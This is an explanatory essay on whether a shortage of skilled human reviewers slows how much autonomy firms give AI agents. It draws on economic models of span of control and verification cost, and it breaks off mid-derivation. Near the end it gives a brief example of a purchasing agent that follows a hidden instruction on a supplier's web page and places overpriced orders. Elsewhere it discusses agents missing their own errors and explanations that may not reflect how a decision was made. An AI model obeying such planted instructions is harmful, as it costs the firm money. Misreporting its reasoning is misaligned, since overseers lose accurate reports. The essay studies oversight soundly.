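# Does a shortage of skilled supervisors slow the autonomy that firms give to AI agents?

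## What does it mean to give an AI agent autonomy, and who supervises it?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and takes actions along the way, such as changing files or sending payments. Software teams adopted agents first, and other departments have begun to follow. A firm that adopts an agent must decide how much the agent may do before a person checks the result, and often few people are competent to check it. Firms may respond to this shortage by holding agents back until someone can check the work or by letting the work go through unchecked, but which they do is disputed.

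There is no standard definition of an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that even the leading developers stress different things. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition emphasizes a language model directing its own process and use of tools. An agent's ability to act is what matters for supervision. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe the usual design, in which a language model turns the user's goal into a plan and an "action layer" carries it out through files, programs and connected services. An agent that gets a bank account number wrong may therefore pay a stranger, where a chatbot would only give a wrong answer. The user also lets the agent decide how to reach the goal, and a bad choice of method can do damage even when every step runs without error.

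### One invoice at four levels of autonomy

An AI agent's autonomy is how far it may act without a person approving or checking what it does. Supplier invoices are a convenient example because nearly every firm gets them and mistakes cost money.

Microsoft sells an agent for this job as part of its Business Central accounting software. According to Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview*, the agent monitors a mailbox, picks up PDF invoices, extracts the text, looks for the supplier in the company's records and suggests an account for each line. It then drafts a purchase invoice. The person in charge, whom Microsoft calls the "agent supervisor", looks over the incoming email, helps when the agent cannot identify the supplier, and reviews the draft.

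Suppose an invoice arrives for €4,800 of office chairs. At the lowest level of autonomy, *assist*, a clerk processes it and the agent helps on request, perhaps by reading the amount off the PDF. At the next level, *recommend*, the agent proposes the complete entry and the clerk posts it, correcting it first if necessary. An agent that *acts with approval* can post the invoice and send the payment itself, but only after the clerk approves. An agent that *acts autonomously* posts and pays without waiting for approval, and the clerk finds out from a log, if at all.

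Engineers have drawn up finer scales. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses five levels, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. These match the four levels above only roughly, since the approver signs off only on consequential actions and on problems the agent cannot get past. But the paper's main argument, that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, applies to both scales. A very able agent may have to ask before each action, while a mediocre one can run unattended on small, well-defined chores. A firm short of reviewers can therefore lower or raise an agent's autonomy without changing the product.

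The Payables Agent is somewhere between recommending and acting with approval. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, it never posts an invoice without a person's approval, and it also needs approval to create a new supplier or turn a draft into a purchase invoice. The overview describes looser supervision, in which the supervisor's review of the invoice details depends on the settings and the agent's confidence. Microsoft intends to make some of the steps optional in time.

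### Autonomy on paper and in use

The autonomy that a firm grants by policy can differ a good deal from the autonomy that agents exercise. Firms can find plenty of advice on setting the policy. In *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority*, written for the World Economic Forum, Duet recommends a single record of what an agent may do, under which conditions and with whose oversight. The firm then widens that scope as the agent proves reliable, or narrows it. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* announced a government framework that similarly calls for limits on the agent's powers before it starts and defined checkpoints at which a person must approve.

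How much autonomy an agent has in practice depends on what the person asked to approve its actions does. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how this works in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, users must approve every action, but they can switch to automatic approval, and more experienced users do so more often. An employer whose policy assumes the default may believe that a person approves each step long after staff have changed the setting.

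Anthropic also found that experienced users interrupt the agent more often than beginners do, so some of them have switched to another kind of supervision rather than become careless. Anthropic judged that its models could already handle more autonomy than users were giving them.

### What a supervisor does

Supervision begins before the agent starts, when someone decides which mailbox it may read, which records it may change and the sum above which it must stop and ask. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed experienced software developers and found that many put considerable effort into this stage, setting limits and drafting plans with the agent, partly so that they would have less to check later.

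The supervisor can then watch the agent work and stop it. Microsoft provides a side panel for this that shows the agent's progress and its reasons for each suggestion. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched agents work, and instead gave them small tasks and looked at the finished product.

Most people think of oversight as checking results, which is harder than it looks because a result can appear correct even when the agent has made a mistake. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to average the speeds of a group of fruit flies. Its answer fell within the permitted error, but only because it had used the speed of a single fly that happened to be typical of the group. A similar mistake in accounting would be to record an invoice with the right total in the wrong account.

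How much of an error can be repaired depends on when someone checks the agent's work. A clerk can delete a draft, but money sent to a stranger may never be recovered. For this reason, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a checkpoint belongs before the payment or the sent message, and that one placed afterwards "records consent too late". Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents they examined, 40 clearly described which tools the agent could use, but only two clearly described recovery from mistakes. Developers may have recovery procedures that they do not publish, so the count shows what public documents cover but little about what firms have in place.

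Finally, somebody has to answer for the outcome. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) examines StrongDM, a software company where agents write the code and no employee reads it. According to this analysis, existing law assumes that "someone, somewhere, looked at the work". Passi and Singh worry about the opposite case, in which a named supervisor takes the blame for a failure despite having too little information or control to prevent it.

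### Review and supervisory capacity

Review is a person's check of an agent's action or output, before or after it takes effect. The unreviewed share is the fraction of an agent's actions that no person checks. Both are hard to measure. Any count of approvals probably overestimates review, because a click on "approve" leaves the same record whether or not anyone read the draft. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often approved requests without much thought, being "in a rush to deliver something or to finish something". People who do check can still miss defects. In the *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) experiment, participants tested the work and looked over the results, but they never ran the particular check that would have revealed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, while their success at finding defects varied widely.

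Supervisory capacity is the amount of AI work that a firm's people can competently direct and check. It depends on their hours, skill and tools, and all three are necessary.

The time that supervision takes is the easiest part to calculate. Microsoft caps the Payables Agent at 500 invoices a day. A clerk who spent two minutes on each draft would need 16 hours and 40 minutes to check all 500.

But more clerks help only if they know what to check. When the agent creates a new supplier, the record stays blocked until a person releases it. The usual practice is to phone the supplier's finance department and confirm the bank details before releasing the record. A temporary worker who doesn't know this can release the record as quickly as an accountant can, but may do so without confirming the details.

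How much work a skilled supervisor can check in an hour depends on their tools. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents, producing a log of 7,230 words. A reviewer with only that log would need longer to check the answer than to look it up. Passi and Singh also list authority among the things supervisors need, which is reasonable because a clerk who spots a bad payment but isn't allowed to stop it achieves very little.

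### Two hypotheses about the shortage

The brake hypothesis holds that scarce supervisory capacity makes firms delegate less, or more slowly. Managers who expect to be held responsible for an agent's mistakes will not want more output than their people can check. Checking everything takes up much of the time the agent saved, which makes delegation less appealing. MIT Sloan's *How to navigate the age of agentic AI* says that too much supervision can cancel the benefit of autonomy, while too little exposes the firm to operational and legal risk. Under the brake hypothesis, firms take the risk of too little supervision seriously enough to wait. The span of control, meaning the number of workers or agents one supervisor can oversee, then limits how much they delegate.

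According to the unsupervised-deployment hypothesis, the same scarcity leads firms to deploy agents without adequate review. The agent's output looks finished, a competitor may already be using something similar, and only the review is delaying its use. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes a team at OpenAI that moved almost all review to other agents after human checking became the bottleneck, reasoning that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". Lopopolo adds that this would be irresponsible where output is low, and warns against assuming that the team's methods carry over to others without similar investment. The reasoning also does not always hold in accounts payable, where corrections can be expensive.

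Another argument on this side is that the shortage makes itself worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) collects studies in which people took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy, and concludes that people become less able to oversee agents as the agents take on more. Some of those studies concern chatbots, so the conclusion about agents is partly a forecast.

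A firm that reads one stationery invoice in twenty may have judged the risk correctly, so its supervision may still be "adequate" in the sense of the second hypothesis. That hypothesis also requires a shortage of supervisors to be the cause, so a firm that leaves small invoices unread while it has idle accountants is not evidence for it.

### What a short-handed firm can do

Hold or slow is one answer among several. Take an accounts office whose agent drafts more invoices than the staff can read.

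| Response | In the accounts office | Effect on the unreviewed share |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy less | Give the agent only as many invoices as the clerks can read | Stays low |
| Add reviewers | Hire accountants, or train the clerks | Stays low if they keep pace |
| Check a sample | Read one invoice in ten, and all those above €5,000 | Rises by a known amount |
| Use automated checks | Let software flag changed bank details or duplicate bills | Rises, with some protection |
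| Approve without reading | Click through the queue | Rises, though the records show full review |
| Drop review | Let the agent post and pay | Rises to the whole |

An automated check is a test or software monitor that judges an agent's work in place of a person. It raises the unreviewed share by definition, but it may well catch errors that a tired clerk would miss, so a high unreviewed share does not necessarily mean a high error rate. Microsoft says its Payables Agent does not match purchase orders or detect anomalies, so a customer who wants either check must find it elsewhere.

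Firms can drop human review as an open policy, but few will announce that they approve work without reading it. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) states the rule at StrongDM: "Code must not be reviewed by humans". The company relies on automated tests instead.

### What one would expect to see

If a shortage of skilled supervisors slows delegation, firms with more competent reviewers should delegate more to agents than otherwise similar firms. Delegation should also increase after a firm trains staff or buys better review tools. Where reviewers are scarce, agents' drafts should pile up awaiting review, and managers should cite the lack of reviewers as their reason for limiting agents to recommendations. Low delegation alone is weak evidence of such a shortage, since the agent may be bad at the job or cost too much.

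If a shortage of supervisors leads firms to deploy agents without supervision, the volume of agent work should grow while the hours spent on review stay flat. Approvals would get faster even though the work was no easier. More users would switch to automatic approval, and customers or auditors would be the first to find more of the errors. Some use might never appear in the firm's records because employees turn to shadow AI, which is AI used without their organization's approval or knowledge.

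One firm can fit both descriptions. Its finance director may allow the invoice agent only to make recommendations, while its programmers release code that nobody has read. Both can also happen within a single office. Suppose a firm receives 1,000 invoices a month and would give them all to an agent if it had enough staff to check them, but its clerks can check only 300. The manager gives the agent 600 and has staff process the other 400 by hand. The shortage has cut delegation by 40 percent, but it has also left half of the agent's invoices unchecked, when all of them would have been checked with enough staff.

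## Why might scarce supervision slow delegation?

Since at least the 1950s, economists have argued that the time of experienced managers limits how much a firm can take on. A manager who gives an agent 600 invoices instead of 1,000 because the clerks cannot keep up is doing roughly what they would expect. But they had human subordinates in mind, and parts of the argument change when the subordinates are AI agents.

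### Growing no faster than managers can train managers

Edith Penrose's *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959) argues that a firm's managers limit its growth. *50th Anniversary of Penrose (1959)* (Mahoney, 2009) explains that managers become valuable to a particular firm by working in it and with each other, and that a firm cannot buy this experience on the job market. It can hire outsiders, but the people already there must give up time "even to greet, let alone to install and instruct, the new personnel". The managers a firm has today therefore limit how many new ones it can absorb by next year.

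In Penrose's account, a shortage of managers limits how fast a firm can grow. Mahoney notes that Penrose was concerned with the size of firms only incidentally. The shortage eases as newcomers learn the business and can train others, and as managers who planned one expansion become free for the next. Kor and Mahoney (2004) likewise read Penrose as saying that managerial and technical talent is the bottleneck on growth in a particular period.

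Suppose four accountants know a firm's suppliers well enough to check an agent's work, and training a newcomer takes half of one accountant's day for six months. If all four train someone, the firm will have eight competent reviewers after six months, but until then it will have the equivalent of only two. While it prepares to delegate more, it must give the agent fewer invoices or leave more of them unchecked. If every reviewer keeps training newcomers at that rate, the firm could still have 16 reviewers after a year and 32 after eighteen months. If Penrose's argument carries over to agents, then, delegation should rise in steps, with pauses while people learn, and a firm that seems hesitant to delegate this year may delegate more next year, once its new reviewers are trained.

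A firm can also exceed Penrose's limit. In Mahoney's summary, a firm that "deliberately or inadvertently" expands faster than its people gain experience becomes less efficient. Expanding that fast is harder with human staff, because the firm must find and hire the extra workers, but it can start a hundred more copies of an AI agent in an afternoon.

### Control lost between layers

When one manager cannot oversee everybody, the firm can put managers under managers. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, argued that each added layer reduces control, because some is lost every time an instruction goes down a level or a report comes up. He defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies.

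His evidence came from psychology. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes his account of an experiment in which eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl, each copying the previous drawing. The last drawing was recognizably a cat. People in such chains often believe they have passed on everything important.

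Losses multiply at each step down the hierarchy, so if 90 percent of an instruction survives the first step and 95 percent of that survives the second, 85.5 percent reaches the worker. In the simplest version of the model, every manager has s subordinates and every step preserves the same fraction, a. A firm with n levels then has s^(n−1) production workers, whose output is proportional to (a × s)^(n−1). If s is ten and a is 90 percent, an extra level multiplies the number of production workers by ten but output by only nine. As levels are added, wages eventually exceed revenue, so the firm stops growing.

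A firm can avoid extra levels by giving each manager more subordinates, but each subordinate then gets less attention, which weakens control. A hundred workers need three levels if every manager handles ten people, and four if every manager handles five. The better arrangement depends on whether divided attention or the extra handover between levels reduces control more.

A firm short of reviewers may be tempted to use software for the extra layers, as Lopopolo's team at OpenAI did when it moved review to other agents. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, proves a result much like Williamson's for chains of agents. In Han's example, one agent retrieves a loan applicant's file, a second assesses the risk and a third decides. If the second agent's summary omits an important detail about income, the third cannot recover it, and neither can a person who reads only the final decision.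 The bank can fix this by keeping the intermediate records, but somebody has to read them.

Han's measurements are less regular than the theorem would suggest. On one small model, the verdict carried 0.30 bits of information about the case when a single agent decided, 0.09 bits with forty agents and 0.20 bits with fifty. The larger teams also had more agents working side by side and more text to read, so the figures cannot isolate the effect of a longer chain.

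Economists have had trouble showing that supervision must limit a firm's size. Williamson assumed that some control is lost at each level of management. Mookherjee's *Incentives in Hierarchies* (2009) reviews later attempts to explain this loss, beginning with a 1978 model by Calvo and Wellisz in which people shirk unless someone may catch them. If workers know exactly when a supervisor is watching, they work only then, so supervision must grow in step with the workforce at each level until the owner has no time left to supervise. But if the checks are unannounced, one supervisor can keep several people working, and supervisors can be kept working the same way, so the firm can grow without limit.

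Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this conclusion because they say it needs "brave additional assumptions", and they cite a mathematical refutation from 1981. Mookherjee finds that it still holds in several more realistic variations. The two sides are partly arguing about different problems, since surprise inspections discourage shirking but don't stop details from being lost as honest reports move up the hierarchy.

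For AI agents, the garbled message is probably the more relevant problem. A manager can use surprise checks to learn how often an agent makes mistakes, but the checks don't give the agent a worker's reason to be careful, because it has no wages to lose.

### Experts who handle the exceptions

Supervisors do not have to look at everything. In a model that Luis Garicano published in 2000, less knowledgeable people do the routine work and pass only the problems they cannot solve to people who know more. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described his own job similarly: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." Economists call this arrangement a knowledge hierarchy, or management by exception.

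Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI agents to this model. Every worker, human or AI, takes on one problem at a time and can solve a share z of them alone. The rest go to a "solver", and each request uses up a fraction h of the solver's time, whether or not the solver knows the answer. A solver with n workers spends h × n × (1 − z) of the available time on requests. The firm adds workers until this equals 1, which gives:

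n = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

Ide and Talamàs set h at one half in their graphs. At that value, one solver can support about 3.5 agents that can each solve 42.5 percent of their problems alone, or about 13 agents that can each solve 85 percent, because the better agents need less help. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, but they show how better agents can ease the limit that scarce supervision places on delegation, even when the firm hires nobody.

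The model gives the brake hypothesis less support in another respect. Ide and Talamàs assume that computing power is plentiful and human time is scarce, so there are more agents than people can help. Firms put the surplus agents to work alone and sell whatever they manage to produce, rather than leaving them idle until a solver is free. Scarce expertise therefore limits how many agents get human help without reducing the number that work.

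Firms in the model have no reason to keep surplus agents waiting, because they lose only the output when an agent fails to solve a problem. They would have some reason to do so if failures did damage, as a misdirected payment does.

Ide and Talamàs also consider AI that can only advise people, whether because of regulation or technical limits. Some computing power then stands idle, and total output is lower than with autonomous AI, but the least knowledgeable workers do better if the advice is good enough to be worth having. These constraints limit delegation, but they come from outside the firm, not from a manager's reluctance to delegate.

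Human expertise remains scarce even when people and machines know different things. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops the assumption that one party's knowledge contains the other's, and human time still limits how many joint human and AI organizations can form. In this setting, a supervisor may be unable to solve some problems that the agent can, so the term "supervisor" fits only loosely.

Management by exception also requires workers to know when to ask. A clerk who cannot identify a supplier usually notices the problem, but the laboratory agent that measured one fruit fly instead of the whole group did not detect its error, so it had nothing to report. When agents do not detect their own failures, the supervisor has to look for them, which means reading a lot of work that turns out to be fine.

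### How many agents can one person supervise?

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) consider it crucial to establish how many agents an expert can oversee "without excessive fatigue, and with an acceptably low error rate". They give no number, and any number would depend on the work.

Let T be the minutes a supervisor has for review each day, q the number of tasks each agent completes, e the share of those tasks that the supervisor reviews, and m the minutes per review. Each agent then creates q × e × m minutes of reviewing. Dividing the supervisor's time by that amount gives the span of control:

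n = T / (q × e × m)

Suppose a supervisor has 360 minutes a day for reviews, each agent completes 40 tasks a day, and each review takes six minutes. Reviewing all of one agent's tasks takes 240 minutes, so the supervisor can manage one and a half agents. If the supervisor reviews only 10 percent of tasks, each agent takes 24 minutes and the supervisor can manage 15.

| Share reviewed | Agents per supervisor | Tasks completed | Tasks reviewed | Tasks unreviewed |
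|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 50% | 3 | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| 25% | 6 | 240 | 60 | 180 |
| 10% | 15 | 600 | 60 | 540 |

The supervisor reads 60 tasks a day in every row, so the larger span comes entirely from leaving work unreviewed. A manager who boasts of 15 agents per employee may only be describing employees who check a smaller share of the work. To review everything those 15 agents produce, the supervisor would have to check each task in 36 seconds.

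The formula is close to Garicano's. If agents pass one problem in ten up to the supervisor and solve the other nine correctly, e is 0.1 and the span is again 15, but the 540 unreviewed tasks are all correct. Suppose instead that the supervisor picks 60 tasks at random and the agents make mistakes in 5 percent of their work, or 30 tasks a day. The sample would contain about three of those 30 tasks, and even a perfect reviewer would miss the other 27 or so. The risk of leaving the same share of tasks unreviewed therefore depends on who chooses the tasks for review, and how well.

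A firm can also raise the span by reducing m, the time a competent review takes. If better tools cut that time from six minutes to three, a supervisor can review all the work of three agents instead of one and a half. This is preferable to leaving some work unread, but the six minutes is an invented figure, and the calculation also depends on supervisors reviewing as carefully at the end of the day as at the start, which they often don't.

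Full review can also leave little gain from delegation. Suppose a clerk could do the same task by hand in eight minutes. In 360 minutes, the clerk could finish 45 tasks alone or review 60 done by an agent. The value of that one-third increase has to cover the cost of the agent. If a proper review also took eight minutes, there would be no increase, and a sensible manager would leave the work with the clerk. Tomašev and colleagues expect something similar for high-consequence tasks, where the overhead of rigorous monitoring could make people cheaper than agents. A manager who counts the cost of reviews could therefore have reason to limit delegation even without being nervous about agents.

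The right value of e varies with the task. Tomašev and colleagues call for stricter limits on irreversible actions, such as making a financial trade, than on drafting an email, and accept looser oversight of routine work. With the figures above, one person might supervise 15 agents that draft letters but only 1.5 that send money. Scarce supervision would then slow delegation most in work where mistakes do the most harm. A firm could have many agents in marketing and hardly any in its treasury without being inconsistent.

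### A ceiling on defensible authority

Han makes the most direct argument that a limit on checking should restrict the autonomy of AI agents, but the limit is a shortage of evidence rather than of people. A bank that refuses a loan may have to explain the decision to an examiner six months later. Han calls the shortfall between the evidence the bank would need and the evidence it has kept the "Verifiability Gap". The bank needs more evidence as the agent gains autonomy. If the agent can refuse the loan itself, instead of summarizing the applicant's file for a person who decides, the bank has to defend what the agent did.

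Han expects that as agents become more capable, the autonomy banks grant them will level off because banks will lack the evidence to defend granting more. This would happen sooner for high-stakes work. Han also expects banks to rely less on reading an agent's explanations, because a fluent explanation may not describe how the agent reached its decision. Banks would instead limit what the agent can do, for example by requiring a person's approval before it closes a money-laundering alert. Finally, Han argues that keeping the evidence reduces speed, flexibility and scope, since the bank must store every tool's responses, every handover between agents, and the version of the model that made the decision.

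A bank could reach this limit even with idle auditors, and hiring more would not raise it. The limit is indirectly connected to supervisory capacity, because good records let a reviewer check more in an hour, while poor ones can make a competent check impossible however long it takes. The money-laundering example also shows that a substitute for one kind of review can create more work for reviewers, because somebody has to give each approval. Han adds that running highly autonomous agents without substantive human review erodes people's ability to verify the work, so the gap widens over time.

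The weak point in the argument is the word "defensible". Banks should not grant more authority than they can justify, but the prediction that they will stop at that limit follows only if they obey this rule. A bank can exceed the limit without noticing any constraint if it expects no examiner to ask for a justification, or hopes to find one when asked.

Han's four studies test whether a bank can reproduce past decisions, so they do not settle this question. In one, Han ran 32 invented financial cases through four successive releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus over 185 days. The second release matched all the original verdicts, but later releases matched as few as 91 percent. In another, a single agent and a team of ten used the same model. Each reproduced its own verdicts perfectly, but the two agreed on only 16 of the 32 cases.

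The other two studies used real credit data. An update to a simple statistical credit model changed 23 of 1,937 decisions. One applicant's score moved from 0.5580 to 0.5488, crossing a cutoff and turning a refusal into a referral. An auditor who had only the updated model could not have reproduced the refusal. Han also found a small language model that gave identical verdicts and records every time on 32 real applications. It approved all of them, including 12 that the earlier credit model had refused. A bank that granted more autonomy on the basis of repeatability would therefore have given it to a model that no longer distinguished between applicants.

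These are good reasons for a bank to be careful, but Han did not observe a bank deciding how much autonomy to grant in any of the studies. Han leaves the three predictions about firms to field research. Han suggests testing the ceiling by checking whether, among banks with the same capacity to verify, risk committees approve more autonomy as agents become more capable.

### If the firm will not skip review

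All of these theories predict slower delegation only if the firm insists on supervision. Penrose's firm can outgrow its managers if it accepts the inefficiency, and Han's bank can exceed its ceiling if it accepts being unable to explain its actions. Ide and Talamàs do not require firms to supervise, and in their model the surplus agents work unsupervised.

The span-of-control formula holds e constant. If a supervisor can fully review 60 tasks a day and the firm has 600 that agents could do, it can hire and train nine more supervisors, or delegate only 60 tasks and do the rest another way. It can also review only a tenth of the tasks, unless the law requires a person to check each one. Hiring nine people takes months, and holding back 540 tasks gives up most of the benefit of using agents. Reviewing a tenth adds no cost until one of the unreviewed tasks goes wrong.

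## When is it rational for a firm to deploy agents without review?

Skipping a review saves the firm the cost of the check but exposes it to any damage the check would have prevented. Even a careful firm may skip the review when the saving exceeds the expected damage. Economists worked out part of this calculation for human staff in the 1990s, starting from the fact that busy superiors approve things they have not read.

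### Signing without knowing

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A finance director who can reject any payment has formal authority over all of them. If the director has time to look into only a few, whoever prepares the rest has real authority over them.

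In their model, a superior and a subordinate both investigate a set of projects that look alike from the outside. With probability E the superior learns what the projects are worth, and with probability e the subordinate does. An informed superior picks the best project for the firm. If only the subordinate is informed, the superior approves the subordinate's proposal, because a blind choice could be worse. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead. The subordinate's choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − E) × e.

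If a subordinate learns the projects' worth 80 percent of the time and the superior does so 90 percent of the time, the subordinate gets their way in 8 percent of cases. If the superior has so much other work that they learn the projects' worth only 20 percent of the time, the figure rises to 64 percent, even though the superior still signs everything.

Approving unread proposals makes sense here because of the assumption that the firm expects to do at least as well with the subordinate's favorite project as with no project, even if the firm would prefer a different one. If the typical proposal did damage, a superior who knew nothing about the proposals would do better to refuse them all. An overloaded manager should therefore approve or refuse unread proposals based on their average quality, and approving them becomes easier to defend as AI agents improve.

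Aghion and Tirole argue that overloading a superior has benefits as well as costs. Subordinates who expect interference have less reason to investigate, so they show more initiative when their superior is too busy to interfere, and the firm's profit could rise or fall. Aghion and Tirole also find that, in one sense, the best organizations always run overloaded.

This benefit probably doesn't extend to AI agents, which have no obvious reason to investigate harder when their supervisor is busy. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, point out that an agent with no interests of its own can still do the wrong thing, because nobody can fully specify its objective, it reads sources its owner never sees, and its owner sees the outcome but often not the reasoning. A firm that overloads its agents' supervisors loses control, as it would with human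 staff, but doesn't gain the extra initiative.

The same paper contains an argument for the brake hypothesis. Work that a superior insists on controlling uses up the superior's attention, which the firm's accounts don't record. Aghion and Tirole conclude that such work should have to offer a higher expected return than work the superior delegates entirely. A firm that follows this advice would turn down some marginal uses of agents because they need too much supervision. It might instead keep those uses and stop supervising them.

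An arrangement between prior approval and full delegation lets the subordinate go ahead and the superior stop the project later, at a cost. The superior steps in only when the loss is larger than the cost of reversing course. This suits filing better than payments, which are harder to reverse. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, adapts Aghion and Tirole's model to the case where an AI agent's owner keeps formal authority but cannot reverse what the agent has already carried out.

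### When checking costs more than the firm will pay

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (February 2026), Catalini, Hui and Wu extend the question from one superior to the whole economy. They argue that the cost of having a machine do a task is falling much faster than the cost of having a person check it. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can.)

The cost to automate a task, c_A, falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. Firms automate once c_A is below the wage of a person who could do the work. The cost to verify the result is:

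c_H = w × t_fb / S_nm

Here w is the wage of the person checking, S_nm is that person's stock of experience, and t_fb is the feedback latency, the time until the true result is known. Latency is milliseconds for a program that fails to compile and years for a venture capital investment. Catalini and colleagues count the whole period, even if the check takes ten minutes, because the person who signed off remains answerable for an undetected mistake until it surfaces.

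At a wage of $60 an hour and a latency of two hours, a checker with an experience of 1 costs $120 per task and one with an experience of 4 costs $30. But experienced people also earn more. If the second checker earns $300 an hour, each task costs $150, which is more than the novice costs. Catalini and colleagues expect experienced checkers to cost more per task in fields where experts are so scarce that their pay rises faster than their speed.

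The firm also has a verification budget, B, which is the most it will pay to check a task. Comparing both costs with their limits gives four zones of work:

| | Checking costs less than B | Checking costs B or more |
|---|---|---|
| **An agent costs less than the wage** | Safe industrial zone: agents work and people check | Runaway risk zone: agents work and nobody checks |
| **An agent costs the wage or more** | Artisan zone: people do work that others could check | Pure tacit zone: people do work that is hard to check |

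More computing power moves tasks from the lower row to the upper one but doesn't help people check them, so tasks that were hard to check stay that way and enter the runaway risk zone. A loss of human experience moves tasks from the left column to the right.

Catalini and colleagues measure the damage as (1 − τ) × (1 − s_v) × L_a, where L_a is the amount of agent work, s_v is the share of it that people can affordably verify, and τ, between 0 and 1, is how well the agents' goals match what people intended. If agents do 1,000 units of work, 60 percent of it is verifiable and τ is 0.9, the other 400 units produce 40 units of waste and hidden risk. Having AI check AI is a cheap way for firms to raise the share of work that counts as verified, but the real risk may grow if the checker has the same blind spots as the agent.

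A firm could instead raise B, its verification budget. In an extension, Catalini and colleagues let firms choose B by weighing the cost of verification against the part of the harm that the firm must pay for. The more of the harm a firm must pay for, the larger the budget it chooses, and if it pays for none, verification falls to the minimum. The budget also rises with the number of agents, because a larger fleet exposes the firm to more harm. MIT Sloan's account of the work leaves out this extension and says only that cheaper deployment will tempt firms to use agents that satisfy visible measures such as speed or volume without properly verifying them.

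### How much of this is assumption?

In the core of Catalini and colleagues' model, firms decide whether to deploy agents based only on the cost of automation. If a task is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, the firm still gives it to an agent. The firm has no option to leave the task with a person, which is what it would do under the brake hypothesis. The core model therefore partly assumes unverified deployment.

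Catalini and colleagues extend their model so that a firm chooses both the number of agents and the verification budget to maximize profit. But they solve only for the budget and take the number of agents as given, so the extension also leaves out the decision that matters most here, which is how many agents to deploy. Only verified work adds to output in their equations, so a firm that could choose task by task would have no reason to pay for unverified work unless customers bought it because they couldn't tell the difference. They describe such a market in words but say they are keeping the full formal treatment for an updated version. Their laboratory's page still lists the original as a working paper.

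Other papers assume instead that the firm must verify an agent's work, and they reach the opposite result, that more expensive verification slows adoption. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), the firm pays a fixed cost to verify a language model's work. A small cost makes no difference to the contract, but a large enough one makes the model not worth using. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) proposes that cheaper ways of assembling services from agents will increase their use less where verification is expensive, because a customer who has to defend the result still needs an expert to look at it. If checking is expensive only because nobody has built good tools for it, this effect should fade as the tools improve.

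In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. They derive the worker's preference rather than assuming it, and find that any of the three options can be preferred.

Their default settings give a worker 8 points for a success and deduct 6 for a failure. The worker succeeds 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent. For a worker who spends 2 points' worth of effort on doing the task by hand, manual work is worth 2.5 points (8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 2). Unchecked delegation is worth 3.1 points because it saves that effort, so a worker who is bad at checking delegates without checking. The employer gains 14 points from a success, loses 12 from a failure, and loses only 30 percent of the points the worker spends on effort. It gets 6.9 points from manual work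 and 4.9 from unchecked delegation, so the worker's rational choice leaves the employer 2 points worse off.

Whether a worker checks an agent's work depends on the worker's skill at checking. A worker with a skill of 1 on Huang and colleagues' scale delegates and checks, which is worth about 4.1 points to the worker and 8.6 to the employer. With less than about a sixth of that skill, the same worker doesn't check at all. The switch from manual work to delegation can be sudden because the worker's payoff is linear in the share of work delegated, so the best share is all or nothing. Huang and colleagues get a smoother transition when they add a rising cost of delegating more.

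They also tried limiting the worker's time. A tight limit can rule out both doing the task by hand and checking it thoroughly, so workers tend to delegate more and check less. This time, the unsupervised-deployment hypothesis follows from the calculation. But this describes a worker's choice, and the employer might respond by taking the agent away. Huang and colleagues suggest paying workers for checking that the employer can observe. The payment would have to depend on something harder to fake than a click on "approve".

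To show how real data could fit the model, the paper uses one clinician's diagnoses from a larger dataset. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on 17 of 38 cases, while the AI matched them on 14. With the AI's help, the clinician matched them on 15 and took about a third less time than alone. The two-case difference could easily be due to chance, but the model would predict faster and slightly worse results from someone who checks too little.

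### Putting a price on review

None of these models gives a simple rule for how much review a firm should skip. Darapaneni and colleagues offer one in the form of an expected cost per action:

T(a) = r × (1 − a) + h × a × (1 + βa)

The unreviewed share of actions is a, the cost of reviewing one action is r, and the expected harm from an unreviewed action is h. The term β makes harm grow faster as the unreviewed share rises, because errors spread through other unreviewed actions. In one example, a purchasing agent reads a supplier's web page containing a hidden instruction to ignore a rival. It places 40 orders at 20 percent above the market price before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread the page would have placed one bad order.

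The firm wants the unreviewed share that makes T as small as possible. Setting the slope of T to zero gives:

a* = (r − h) / (2βh)

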